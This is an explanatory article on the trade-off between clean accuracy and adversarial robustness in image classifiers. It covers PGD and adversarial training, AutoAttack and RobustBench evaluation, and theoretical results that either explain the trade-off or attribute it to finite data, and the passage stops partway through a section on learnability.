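# The trade-off between accuracy and robustness in image classifiers, and whether training-free ensembles can reduce it

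## Adversarial images, robust classifiers and how accuracy is measured

An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Good classifiers label most ordinary photographs correctly, but most of them fail on adversarial images, which are pictures that someone has altered very slightly, usually imperceptibly, so that the classifier returns a wrong label. Researchers can train a classifier to keep its predictions when an attacker alters the image. These robust classifiers tend to make more mistakes on ordinary pictures than standard classifiers, which are trained only for accuracy on ordinary pictures. This is the trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

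### Logits, probabilities and loss

Given a picture, a classifier with K classes computes K real numbers, the logits z₁ to z_K, and the class with the largest logit is its answer. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

With three classes, logits of 5, 3 and 1 give probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The confidence margin is the gap between the two highest probabilities, here 0.75. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Multiplying every logit by 10 keeps the same predicted class but raises the top probability to within about two billionths of 1. A network's confidence therefore depends partly on the scale of its logits, which affects how well attacks on it work and how much its output counts in an average with another network's.

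The usual measure of error in training is the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where y is the true class. In the example, the loss is 0.14 if the first class is correct and 4.14 if the third is. Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss over the training images. An attacker increases the loss by changing the image while the weights stay fixed.

### What the attacker may change

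The network receives a colour picture as a list of numbers, three per pixel, for red, green and blue. Image files usually store each as a whole number from 0 to 255, which programs rescale to between 0 and 1. A perturbation is a second list of the same length that the attacker adds to the first, and the perturbation budget, epsilon, limits its size. The l-infinity norm measures that size by the largest change to any single number. With an l-infinity budget of 8/255, the attacker can therefore raise or lower every number independently by up to 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. A red value of 120 could become anything from 112 to 128, a shift of up to about 3% of the full range.

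The l2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an l2 budget limits the total change. With a budget of 0.5 on a 32-by-32-pixel picture, the attacker can shift one value by half its range, or all 3,072 values by a little over 2 steps each.

Most results on the trade-off come from three public datasets. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set the perturbation budgets below for *RobustBench*, their public leaderboard of robust classifiers. They reasoned that changes this small should leave the true label the same.

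| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Test images | Usual input size | l-infinity budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 32 × 32 | 8/255 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 32 × 32 | 8/255 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | about 1.28 million | 50,000 (validation set) | 224 × 224 | 4/255 |

CIFAR-10 has broad classes such as ship, frog and horse. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes but the same number of pictures, which leaves 500 training images per class instead of 5,000. ImageNet has larger photographs and many similar classes, including dozens of dog breeds. Attacks on ImageNet models take a lot of computation, so researchers often test on a sample. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), for instance, reports accuracies for four robust ImageNet models on 1,000 random validation images. At that sample size, chance alone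 can move an accuracy near 50% by a point or two.

The budget is one part of a threat model, which states what an attacker wants, knows and can do. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. In the usual threat model for image classifiers, the attacker wants any wrong label. A white-box attacker knows the network's full design and weights. A black-box attacker can only send in images and read off the probabilities or the label, and sometimes cannot do even that. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming white-box access because a defence that works only while its method stays secret will not work for long. Cryptographers assume a public algorithm for the same reason. Carlini and colleagues also concede that small norm-bounded changes match real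 threats poorly. An attacker who uses a sticker or rotates the camera is not limited by such a budget. They argue for studying these changes anyway, because a classifier that fails under such mild conditions will almost certainly fail under realistic ones.

### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

The standard way to search for an adversarial image is projected gradient descent, or PGD. One step of it, for an l-infinity budget, is

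$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

The attacker runs the current image xᵗ through the network and computes the gradient of the loss L, which is how fast the loss would grow as each pixel value increases. The budget limits each value separately, so the steepest permitted step uses only the sign of each gradient entry and moves every value up or down by the full step size η. The projection Π then brings any value outside the budget or the valid image range back within those limits.

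In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used seven steps of size 2 on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, and started each search at a random point inside the budget. Suppose a red value is 120 in the original picture and 125 at the random start. If the loss grows with red, the first step takes it to 127. The second would take it to 129, but the projection returns it to 128, the most the budget allows. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size epsilon, the full budget.

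Mądry and colleagues built their training method on the same search. They wrote the aim as a min-max problem, here over n training images:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ of each image that raises the loss most under the current weights θ. In the outer minimization, the trainer looks for weights that keep this worst-case loss small. In practice, the trainer takes a batch of images, runs PGD on each against the current network, and updates the weights on the perturbed images as in ordinary training. Each update requires seven extra forward and backward passes through the network.

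Seven steps may not find the true inner maximum, because the loss is not a concave function of the image. Mądry and colleagues examined how much this matters by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images. The searches ended in many different places, but at nearly the same loss. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The attack used in training still has to be strong. When they trained networks with the single-step method at large budgets, the networks learned to handle that method's narrow set of perturbations but had no resistance to PGD. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes gave every image the same label, although ordinary training could make them accurate.

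### Why a measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a classifier labels correctly. True robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues note that computing this exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so testers run attacks and count the images that the classifier still labels correctly. A successful attack proves that the classifier is not robust on that image, but a failed attack may have missed a perturbation that would cause a wrong label. Measured robust accuracy is therefore at least as high as the true figure, and a better attack can only lower it.

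The measured accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues fell as the attack got stronger, from 56.1% against the single-step attack to 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, later measured 44.04% for the public version of the model, for which the reported figure was 47.04%. Certified methods give a lower bound on the true accuracy under attack by proving that no perturbation can change certain predictions, but this bound is often far too low for networks not trained for certification.

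### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

Gradient masking produces gaps much larger than a few points. A defence masks its gradients when they give an attacker no useful direction even though adversarial images still exist within the budget. The softmax function alone can cause this. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is a sum of terms weighted by 1 − p_y and by the probabilities of the wrong classes, so when p_y is very close to 1, all the weights are close to 0. Finite-precision arithmetic then rounds the gradient to exactly 0, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow.

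Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 model with nearly this property. Its clean accuracy was 81.30%, and a gradient attack (PGD) on the cross-entropy loss only reduced it to 79.67%. A more varied set of attacks reduced it to 40.22%. PGD also gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness when the logits were divided by a constant, which doesn't change the model's predictions.

Masking also has less accidental causes. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe defences with steps that have no derivative, defences that randomise the image or the network, and defences whose chain of computations is so long that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Seven of the nine defences they examined relied on one of these effects, but adversarial training did not. They also list signs of masking. One is a single-step attack beating an iterative one.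 Another is a black-box attack beating a white-box attack, since the white-box attacker can do everything the black-box attacker can. A third is an attack that sometimes fails even with an unlimited budget, which lets the attacker replace the whole image.

For these reasons, Carlini and colleagues regard a test with off-the-shelf attacks as nearly worthless by itself. They ask for adaptive attacks, which are designed to break a particular defence using full knowledge of how it works. If a defence contains a step without a derivative, for example, an adaptive attacker substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. However, adaptive attacks take skill and time, and two testers may design different ones, so the results are hard to compare across defences.

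### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack as a common minimum test that needs no tuning. It runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the previous ones failed to break, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail.

Two of the four are versions of Auto-PGD, which chooses its own step size. It begins with a step of twice epsilon and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss found has stalled, it halves the step and resumes from the best image so far. One version maximises the cross-entropy loss. The other uses a loss that Croce and Hein built to withstand the scaling problem, the difference of logits ratio:

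$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. For logits of 5, 3 and 1, with the first class correct, the value is −0.5, and it is still −0.5 after multiplication by 10. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant that pushes the image in turn towards each of nine likely wrong classes.

The third component is the Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) attack from *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019). It searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. At each step, it approximates the boundary between two classes as a flat surface and moves the image towards that surface, with a bias towards the original image. Whenever the image has crossed the boundary, the attack moves it part of the way back. The first three components are all white-box attacks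 that use gradients.

The fourth attack, *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), uses no gradients. It starts by adding random vertical stripes to the image, then repeatedly changes the colour of a randomly placed square and keeps the change if it brings the classifier closer to an error. The squares shrink as the search goes on. Because the attack uses only the classifier's output scores, masked gradients do not stop it.

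AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one of 49 models from published defences, and the difference exceeded ten points for 13 of them. Its result is still only an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out that AutoAttack doesn't show how far this figure is from the worst case. Their own combinations of attacks matched or beat it on up to 10 of 13 defences under the l-infinity norm, and they found that model rankings change with the choice of epsilon. Results also depend on an attack's implementation and settings. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) reports that Auto-PGD is near-optimal in its original code but drastically weaker in one widely available software library. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a shortened AutoAttack, without FAB and with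 40 steps instead of 100, and reported figures about half a point higher than the leaderboard's.

### RobustBench

The RobustBench leaderboard uses AutoAttack as its standard test and accepts only classifiers on which that test is likely to work. A model must generally have non-zero gradients. It must also give the same output each time for the same image, which rules out randomised defences, and must not solve an optimisation problem while classifying. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues explain that defences outside these limits often make gradient attacks harder without making the classifier much more robust. They rerun the evaluation instead of accepting the figures from each model's authors.

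AutoAttack can miss adversarial images even when a model follows the leaderboard's rules, so a second column gives the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure from any evaluation, including adaptive ones. The leaderboard also flags a model as potentially unreliable if Square Attack lowers its accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished, since a black-box attack should find little that they missed. One CIFAR-10 model prompted this flag. Its paper reported 52.4% robust accuracy, but AutoAttack found 18.50%, and running Square Attack with 30 random restarts instead of one reduced that to 7.40%. The second column is safer to use for unusual designs, such as combinations of several networks.

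### The loss in numbers

The CIFAR-10 table on RobustBench includes one standard classifier for comparison, a WideResNet-28-10, a convolutional network 28 layers deep with ten times the usual number of channels per layer. Its clean accuracy is 94.78%, but its robust accuracy is 0% because AutoAttack can make it misclassify all 10,000 test images with changes within 8/255. The adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues, presented at a conference in 2018, has 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy. Its error rate on unaltered images is about two and a half times that of the standard network.

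The two networks differ in depth, with 34 layers in the robust one, but depth does not explain the gap. Mądry and colleagues reported that their architecture reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. The robust model is not an outlier either. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 41 robust CIFAR-10 models with standard networks of the same architecture and found a mean loss of 7.9 points in clean accuracy.

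When attackers rarely target a classifier, the extra errors from robust training still occur every day, while the protection seldom matters. This loss of accuracy may be inherent in the task, or it may come from limited data and imperfect training. The practical question is whether combining a trained robust network with a trained standard one, without further training, can recover the lost accuracy and keep the resistance to attack.

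## Theorems in which robustness costs accuracy

Researchers have proved for several kinds of artificial data that no classifier can have both the highest possible clean accuracy and the highest possible robust accuracy, so the loss of accuracy is inherent in the task. A proof that covers every possible classifier also covers any combination of two networks, since the combination is itself a classifier. A theorem can explain the loss on photographs only if photographs have the property that its proof relies on.

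### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task with two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each example consists of d + 1 numbers, called features:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,\,1)$$

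The first feature matches the label with probability p, for example 0.95. Each of the others is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean slightly above zero for one class and slightly below zero for the other.

Suppose d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature gives the right class only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 is still centred at 0.03 for the positive class, but its standard deviation is 0.01. Zero is therefore three standard deviations away, and the sign of the average is right 99.87% of the time, compared with 95% for the first feature alone.

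An attacker with an l-infinity budget of 2η, here 0.06, can subtract 0.06 from every weak feature of a positive example and add 0.06 to every weak feature of a negative one. This moves the centre of the weak features from 0.03 to −0.03 for positive examples and from −0.03 to 0.03 for negative ones, so they now follow the distribution of the wrong class. The accuracy of the averaging rule falls to 0.13%. The attacker cannot change the sign of the first feature with this budget, because that feature is always +1 or −1, so a classifier that uses only the first feature keeps its 95% accuracy.

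Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can do much better than choose between these two rules. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy against this budget is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

The proof compares attacked examples with clean ones. Let A be the classifier's error rate on clean examples whose first feature is right, and B its error rate on clean examples whose first feature is wrong. Its overall clean error is then pA + (1 − p)B. Now take a positive example with a right first feature and reverse its weak features. The result is indistinguishable from a clean negative example with a wrong first feature. The classifier labels the attacked example correctly only when it would mislabel that clean one, which happens at rate B. By the same argument, it labels attacked examples with a wrong first feature correctly at rate A. Since p is at least 1/2,

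$$pB+(1-p)A\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\bigl[\,pA+(1-p)B\,\bigr]\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With p = 0.95, the factor is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy, the bound on robust accuracy is also 95%, which a classifier using only the first feature achieves. Each percentage point of clean accuracy above 95% lowers the bound by 19 points. Choosing at random between the two rules comes close to this bound, and no combination of them can exceed it.

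Training can push a classifier to either extreme of the trade-off. Tsipras and colleagues proved this for a support vector machine, a type of linear classifier, with slightly stronger weak features (η of at least 4/√d) and p no higher than 0.975. Ordinary training gave more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training set the weights of all the weak features to zero, so clean and robust accuracy were both p.

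The theorem depends on p being less than 1, so that the features an attacker cannot reverse leave some labels undetermined. If p were 1, the first feature alone would give perfect clean and robust accuracy. Nobody has shown that the robust features of photographs leave labels undetermined, and people seem to recognise most photographs without relying on fragile patterns. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use fragile patterns that people ignore.

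They also looked for the same mechanism in real data, using a linear classifier that separates handwritten fives from sevens. The strongest l-infinity attack lowers a linear classifier's score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so a pixel is worth using only if its average correlation with the label exceeds about ε. As this predicts, the adversarially trained classifier did not use pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold, while the standard one used even very weakly correlated pixels. On the training images, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 98.38% to 94.05% and raised robust accuracy from 13.69% to 76.05%. Ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels made the classifier more robust than adversarial training did.

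A larger budget raises the threshold, so clean accuracy should fall as the training budget grows. For a CIFAR-10 network, it fell from 92.20% with ordinary training to 89.64%, 86.54% and 79.57% at budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. This is weak evidence for the theory, because larger budgets also make training harder.

### Non-robust features in photographs

The weak features in this model are artificial, but Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that real image datasets contain similar patterns, which they call non-robust features. These patterns predict the label well, but small perturbations can reverse them and people cannot make sense of them.

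In their main experiment, they took a training picture, say of a dog, and perturbed it slightly towards another class, such as cat. It still looked like a dog to a person, but they labelled it "cat". They did this throughout the training set, trained a new network on the result in the ordinary way, and tested it on unmodified pictures with their true labels.

One version of the experiment assigned each picture a random target class, so the picture's visible content gave no information about its new label. The other version chose the target based on the original class. If every dog was relabeled "cat", for instance, a network could learn that dog shapes mean "cat", but it would then mislabel real dogs in the test. In both versions, the networks learned to classify ordinary test images. They could only have learned this from the perturbations, which must therefore contain patterns that also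 occur in unmodified pictures of the target class.

Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set meant to contain only robust features. Ordinary training on it produced a network with good robustness, which suggests that a network's vulnerability depends partly on the patterns in its training data.

These results support one part of Tsipras and colleagues' explanation, that standard classifiers can gain accuracy from patterns an attacker controls. They don't establish whether the robust patterns in a photograph are enough to identify it, which corresponds to the question of whether p is less than 1. A network might use a fragile pattern even when a robust one would give the same answer, and in that case losing the fragile pattern would not reduce accuracy.

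Later work also disputes how widely the account applies. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial images are bugs, because they exploit weaknesses in one set of weights without adding or removing any feature of the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful in general. Researchers extract them using networks trained on labelled images, so their usefulness may be specific to that kind of training.

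### Natural error, boundary error and the TRADES loss

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, started from the ways in which a classifier can fail under attack. It may already mislabel the unmodified image, which counts towards its natural error. Or it may label that image correctly but change its answer somewhere within the budget, which counts towards its boundary error. No image belongs to both groups, and every failure belongs to one of them, so

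$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues has a natural error of 12.86% and a boundary error of 43.10%. The standard network on RobustBench has a natural error of 5.22% and a boundary error of 94.78%. Adversarial training more than halved the boundary error but raised the natural error, which offset a small part of the gain.

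The equation holds for every classifier and dataset, and both errors could be zero, so it cannot by itself show that accuracy and robustness conflict. Zhang and colleagues illustrate a case in which ordinary and adversarial training both reach zero natural error on the training data, and adversarial training gives the lower robust error.

Showing a conflict required an example with a further assumption. Points lie evenly between 0 and 1, and the label alternates between strips of width ε. With ε = 0.1, there are ten strips. A classifier that knows the strips makes no errors without an attack, but an attacker can push every point into a neighbouring strip, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong on half the points with or without an attack, and its robust error of 50% is the lowest possible.

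The conflict arises because every point is within ε of the other class. That is a strong requirement, and the measured distances between classes in the usual image datasets are larger than the standard values of ε.

The practical product of the analysis was a training method called TRADES. Errors are all-or-nothing counts, which gradient descent cannot minimise directly. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced them with a smoother loss φ, such as the logistic loss, which is small for large positive inputs and large for negative ones. For two classes, with a network score f(X) whose sign is the predicted class, TRADES minimises

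$$\mathbb E\left[\phi\bigl(f(X)\,Y\bigr)+\max_{\|X'-X\|\le\varepsilon}\phi\!\left(\frac{f(X)\,f(X')}{\lambda}\right)\right]$$

The term on the left is the ordinary training loss on unmodified images. In the term on the right, an attacker searches within the budget for an image X′ whose score conflicts most with the score of X. If the two scores have opposite signs, their product is negative and the loss is high. This term does not include the true label Y, so it rewards consistent predictions whether or not they are correct. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues instead applies the ordinary loss, with the true label, to the perturbed image.

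When λ is very large, the fraction is close to zero whatever the scores are, so the consistency term barely affects training. In the strip example, the solution then approaches the classifier that labels every strip correctly. As λ approaches zero, the consistency term dominates and the solution approaches the classifier that gives every input the same label. With more than two classes, implementations usually compare the two sets of output probabilities and multiply the result by a weight β, which plays the role of 1/λ. Raising β puts more emphasis on robustness and tends to lower clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

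Zhang and colleagues also proved that the gap between a classifier's robust error and the lowest possible natural error is at most a function of its excess ordinary loss plus the consistency term. The bound is tight in that the two sides are almost equal for some distribution and some classifier. That distribution was chosen for the proof, so the result justifies the form of the loss but doesn't show that accuracy and robustness conflict on photographs. Their method reached about 57% robust accuracy in a setting where earlier defences had reached at most about 47%, and it won a 2018 competition with roughly 2,000 submissions.

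### Exact solutions for Gaussian data

Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, derived the best possible robust classifier for a simple case. The two classes are spherical Gaussians with equal variance, centred at μ and −μ, and the attacker has an l2 budget ε smaller than the length of μ. They proved that the best robust classifier, like the best clean one, has a flat decision boundary.

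Against a flat boundary, the attacker's best move is to push each point straight towards it by ε. This has the same effect as moving each centre inwards by ε, so the robust problem becomes an ordinary one with closer clouds. If π is the share of examples in the class centred at μ, the best thresholds along the line through the two centres are

$$c_{\text{clean}}=\frac{\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}}{2\|\mu\|}\qquad\qquad c_{\text{robust}}=\frac{\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}}{2(\|\mu\|-\varepsilon)}$$

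When the classes are equally common, the logarithm is zero and the two thresholds coincide. The same classifier is then best on both measures, although attacks still cause extra errors. When one class is rarer, the robust threshold lies further towards that class.

Dobriban and colleagues illustrate this with a rare class that makes up 20% of the data, a μ of length 1 and a budget of 0.5. The threshold moves from 0.69 to 1.39, past the centre of the rare class. Their formulas give these error rates:

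| Classifier | Clean error | Robust error | Clean error on the rare class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best clean threshold (0.69) | 11.2% | 20.8% | 38% |
| Best robust threshold (1.39) | 13.7% | 18.6% | 65% |

A classifier that always chose the common class would have an error of 20%, with or without an attack. The classifier that is most accurate on clean data has a slightly higher error than that under attack. The proof compares all possible classifiers, so the trade-off holds for any model and any amount of training data.

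With three classes in a row, the best robust classifier may never predict the middle one. If the middle class's region is narrower than 2ε, an attacker can push every point out of it, so the region only causes errors on the other two classes. The best robust classifier therefore either gives the middle class a region at least 2ε wide or ignores the class, and a tiny change in the class proportions can switch it from one to the other. In one example, the middle class makes up 30% of the data and the best clean classifier has a region for it, but dropping the class lowers the robust error.

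Class imbalance cannot explain the loss on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, where all classes are the same size. But the usual l-infinity budget can make accuracy and robustness conflict even when two classes are equal in size. Dobriban and colleagues found that the best robust linear classifier for this budget shrinks every coordinate of μ towards zero by ε and sets those smaller than ε to zero. This generally tilts the boundary away from the position that gives the best clean accuracy. The same mechanism makes the robust classifier ignore the weak features in the task of Tsipras and colleagues. The exact formulas assume round Gaussian clouds, which the pixel values of photographs do not form.

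### Linear regression and the amount of data

*Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) studies models that predict a number instead of a class. The true value is a weighted sum of Gaussian inputs plus noise, and the model estimates the weights. An attacker with an l2 budget ε can increase the absolute error of every prediction by ε times the length of the model's weight vector. Smaller weights make the model less sensitive to attack but less accurate, and the best compromises are all scaled-down copies of the true weights.

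In their example, the noise and the weights are both normalised to size 1, and the attack budget is 0.5. By their formulas, the true weights give an average squared error of 1.00 on clean inputs and 2.05 under attack. Halving the weights raises the clean error to 1.25 but lowers the error under attack to 1.76.

This conflict arises because the output is a number. Halving all the weights of a linear classifier without a constant term doesn't change the sign of its score, so it would affect neither clean nor robust accuracy. The theorem therefore has little direct bearing on image classifiers, and Javanmard and colleagues write that many natural problems clearly allow a predictor with optimal clean accuracy and high robust accuracy.

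In their model, when there are more weights than training examples, moderate adversarial training reduces the clean error, because shrinking the weights also limits overfitting. With plenty of data, this benefit fades and adversarial training increases the clean error. As the data grow without limit, adversarial training reaches the best possible trade-offs between clean and adversarial error, but more data cannot remove the conflict between them.

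### A 2026 theorem on the shape of the data

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, October 2026) proves a result for Gaussian clouds that need not be round. It concerns linear transformers, a simplified form of the networks behind most language models. These models learn in context, which means they adapt to a new task using labelled examples supplied with the item to classify, without changing their weights. Each task has two equally common classes, and all tasks share the same pair of clouds apart from a rotation.

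If the clouds have covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely they spread in each direction, the best clean and robust classifiers weight the inputs by

$$w_{\text{clean}}=\Sigma^{-1}\mu\qquad\qquad w_{\text{robust}}=(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu$$

The number τ is zero without an attacker and grows with the l2 budget. When the inputs are uncorrelated, the clean classifier divides each mean by that input's variance, while the robust one first adds τ to the variance. The clean classifier can therefore rely heavily on an input that varies little, even if an attacker could easily shift it.

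For example, suppose two inputs both have mean 1 but have variances of 4 and 0.25. The clean classifier gives the lower-variance input 16 times as much weight as the other. At a budget of about 0.82, τ equals 1, and the robust classifier gives it only 4 times as much weight. Switching from the clean to the robust weights lowers clean accuracy from 98.0% to 96.1% and raises robust accuracy from 67.7% to 71.4%. If the two variances were equal, adding τ would shrink both weights by the same factor and leave every prediction unchanged.

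Kumano's theorem generalises this example using r, the number of different variances among the directions that help separate the classes. Adversarial training does not reduce clean accuracy if r is 1, but it reduces it by a fixed positive amount if r is 2 or more, even with infinitely many training tasks and infinitely many labelled examples per task. The round clouds of Dobriban and colleagues have r = 1, which is consistent with their finding that there is no trade-off under an l2 budget when the classes are equal in size.

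The theorem also requires the transformer to have at least r layers and the budget to be smaller than the length of μ. Photographs very probably meet the condition on variances, since broad differences in brightness vary much more than fine detail. But their classes aren't Gaussian, and Kumano lists the Gaussian assumption and the shared structure of the tasks as limits of the theory.

Kumano also trained standard nonlinear transformers with six layers on two-class tasks made from real photographs. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% and raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%. On Caltech-256, clean accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6% and robust accuracy rose from 23.8% to 62.4%. The drop in clean accuracy on Caltech-256 is no larger than the typical variation between training runs, so it is weak evidence of a trade-off.

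### A theorem in which both goals are compatible

A standard classifier's vulnerability does not prove that there is a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) analysed data in which each input combines a few patterns from a large dictionary, plus noise. They proved that ordinary training of a two-layer network on such data gives nearly perfect clean accuracy but nearly zero robust accuracy, even with unlimited data. Adversarial training of the same network gives nearly perfect robust accuracy, and therefore nearly perfect clean accuracy.

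The weakness comes from how gradient descent builds the network's weights. Each neuron learns a useful pattern but also picks up small amounts of many others. A clean input contains only a few patterns, so this mixture hardly affects the output. An attacker can add a little of every pattern at once, which makes the mixture affect the output strongly. Adversarial training removes most of the mixture and keeps the useful pattern.

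The theorem relies on this sparse structure and on a network that can suppress weak signals. Linear classifiers can label the clean data well, but Allen-Zhu and Li proved that such classifiers cannot become robust on it. Sparse combinations of patterns are a common model of images, and in experiments on real networks, adversarial training changed most neurons only slightly, as the theory predicts. The accuracies in these experiments were lower than the nearly perfect ones in the theory. A ResNet-34, a standard convolutional network, had over 80% clean and 0% robust accuracy after ordinary training, while the adversarially trained versions had clean accuracies above 65% and robust accuracies above 42%.

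## Theory and data analysis that put the loss down to finite data and training

Several of the impossibility theorems apply only when classes overlap or lie within an attacker's reach of each other. If photographs of different classes are further apart than that, some classifier is both accurate and robust on them. The loss of accuracy must then come from the amount of data, the network or the training method.

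### Distances between classes

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured how far apart the classes are in four image datasets. For every training and test image, they found the closest training image with a different label, using the l-infinity norm as the distance. If two images are more than 2ε apart, an attacker who can change each pixel value by at most ε cannot turn both into the same picture.

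| Dataset | Budget ε | 2ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (some of the classes) | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

These figures exclude three SVHN images and a few from Restricted ImageNet, which were very noisy or were duplicates with conflicting labels. On CIFAR-10, even the closest two images from different classes differ by 54 steps out of 255 in at least one pixel value, while the perturbation budget lets each image change by at most 8 steps per value. The budget for Restricted ImageNet is smaller than the usual 4/255, but its classes are far enough apart for the usual budget too.

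Separation in this sense is easy to achieve, because a large difference in any one of a CIFAR-10 picture's 3,072 values is enough to put two pictures far apart. The measurements show that the datasets contain almost no near-duplicates with different labels, but not that pictures of the same class lie close together.

Yang and colleagues proved that separated classes always allow a perfect classifier. Let r be half the smallest distance between classes. For a picture x, the classifier computes a score for each class i and chooses the class with the lowest:

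$$f_i(x)=\frac{\mathrm{dist}(x,\ \text{class } i)}{r}$$

An unmodified cat picture scores 0 for "cat" and at least 2 for every other class. Changing the picture by some amount changes its distance to any class by at most that amount. On CIFAR-10, r is 0.106, so an attack of size 0.031 can raise the "cat" score to at most 0.29 and lower the others to no less than 1.71, and the classifier still outputs "cat".

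The scores are locally Lipschitz, meaning that near each data point they change by at most a constant (here 1/r) times the change in the input. Yang and colleagues searched around CIFAR-10 test images for the steepest change in each trained network's output. The average was 426 for a standard network, 26 after adversarial training and 13 with TRADES at β = 6.

None of the four datasets resembles Zhang and colleagues' strip example, in which every point is within ε of the other class. The classes in Tsipras and colleagues' task aren't separated either, because its reliable feature is sometimes wrong and its Gaussian noise can take any value. Both theorems remain true, and Yang and colleagues dispute only the inference that photographs behave the same way. Neither theorem rules out combining two networks into a classifier that is both accurate and robust on separated data.

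### Why an existing classifier may be impossible to learn

The classifier in the proof measures the distance to every picture that could belong to a class. A learning algorithm has only the training pictures, and a new picture of a cat may be closer to a training picture of a dog than to any training picture of a cat. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they took their measurements on samples, while their theorem concerns whole distributions.

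Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, constructed a task in which this difference is extreme. Each input is a list of d numbers. The first d − 1 are each +1 or −1 at random, so they are the coordinates of a corner of a hypercube. A fixed but arbitrary table assigns every corner a label, +1 or −1. The last number is the label multiplied by a tiny constant δ.

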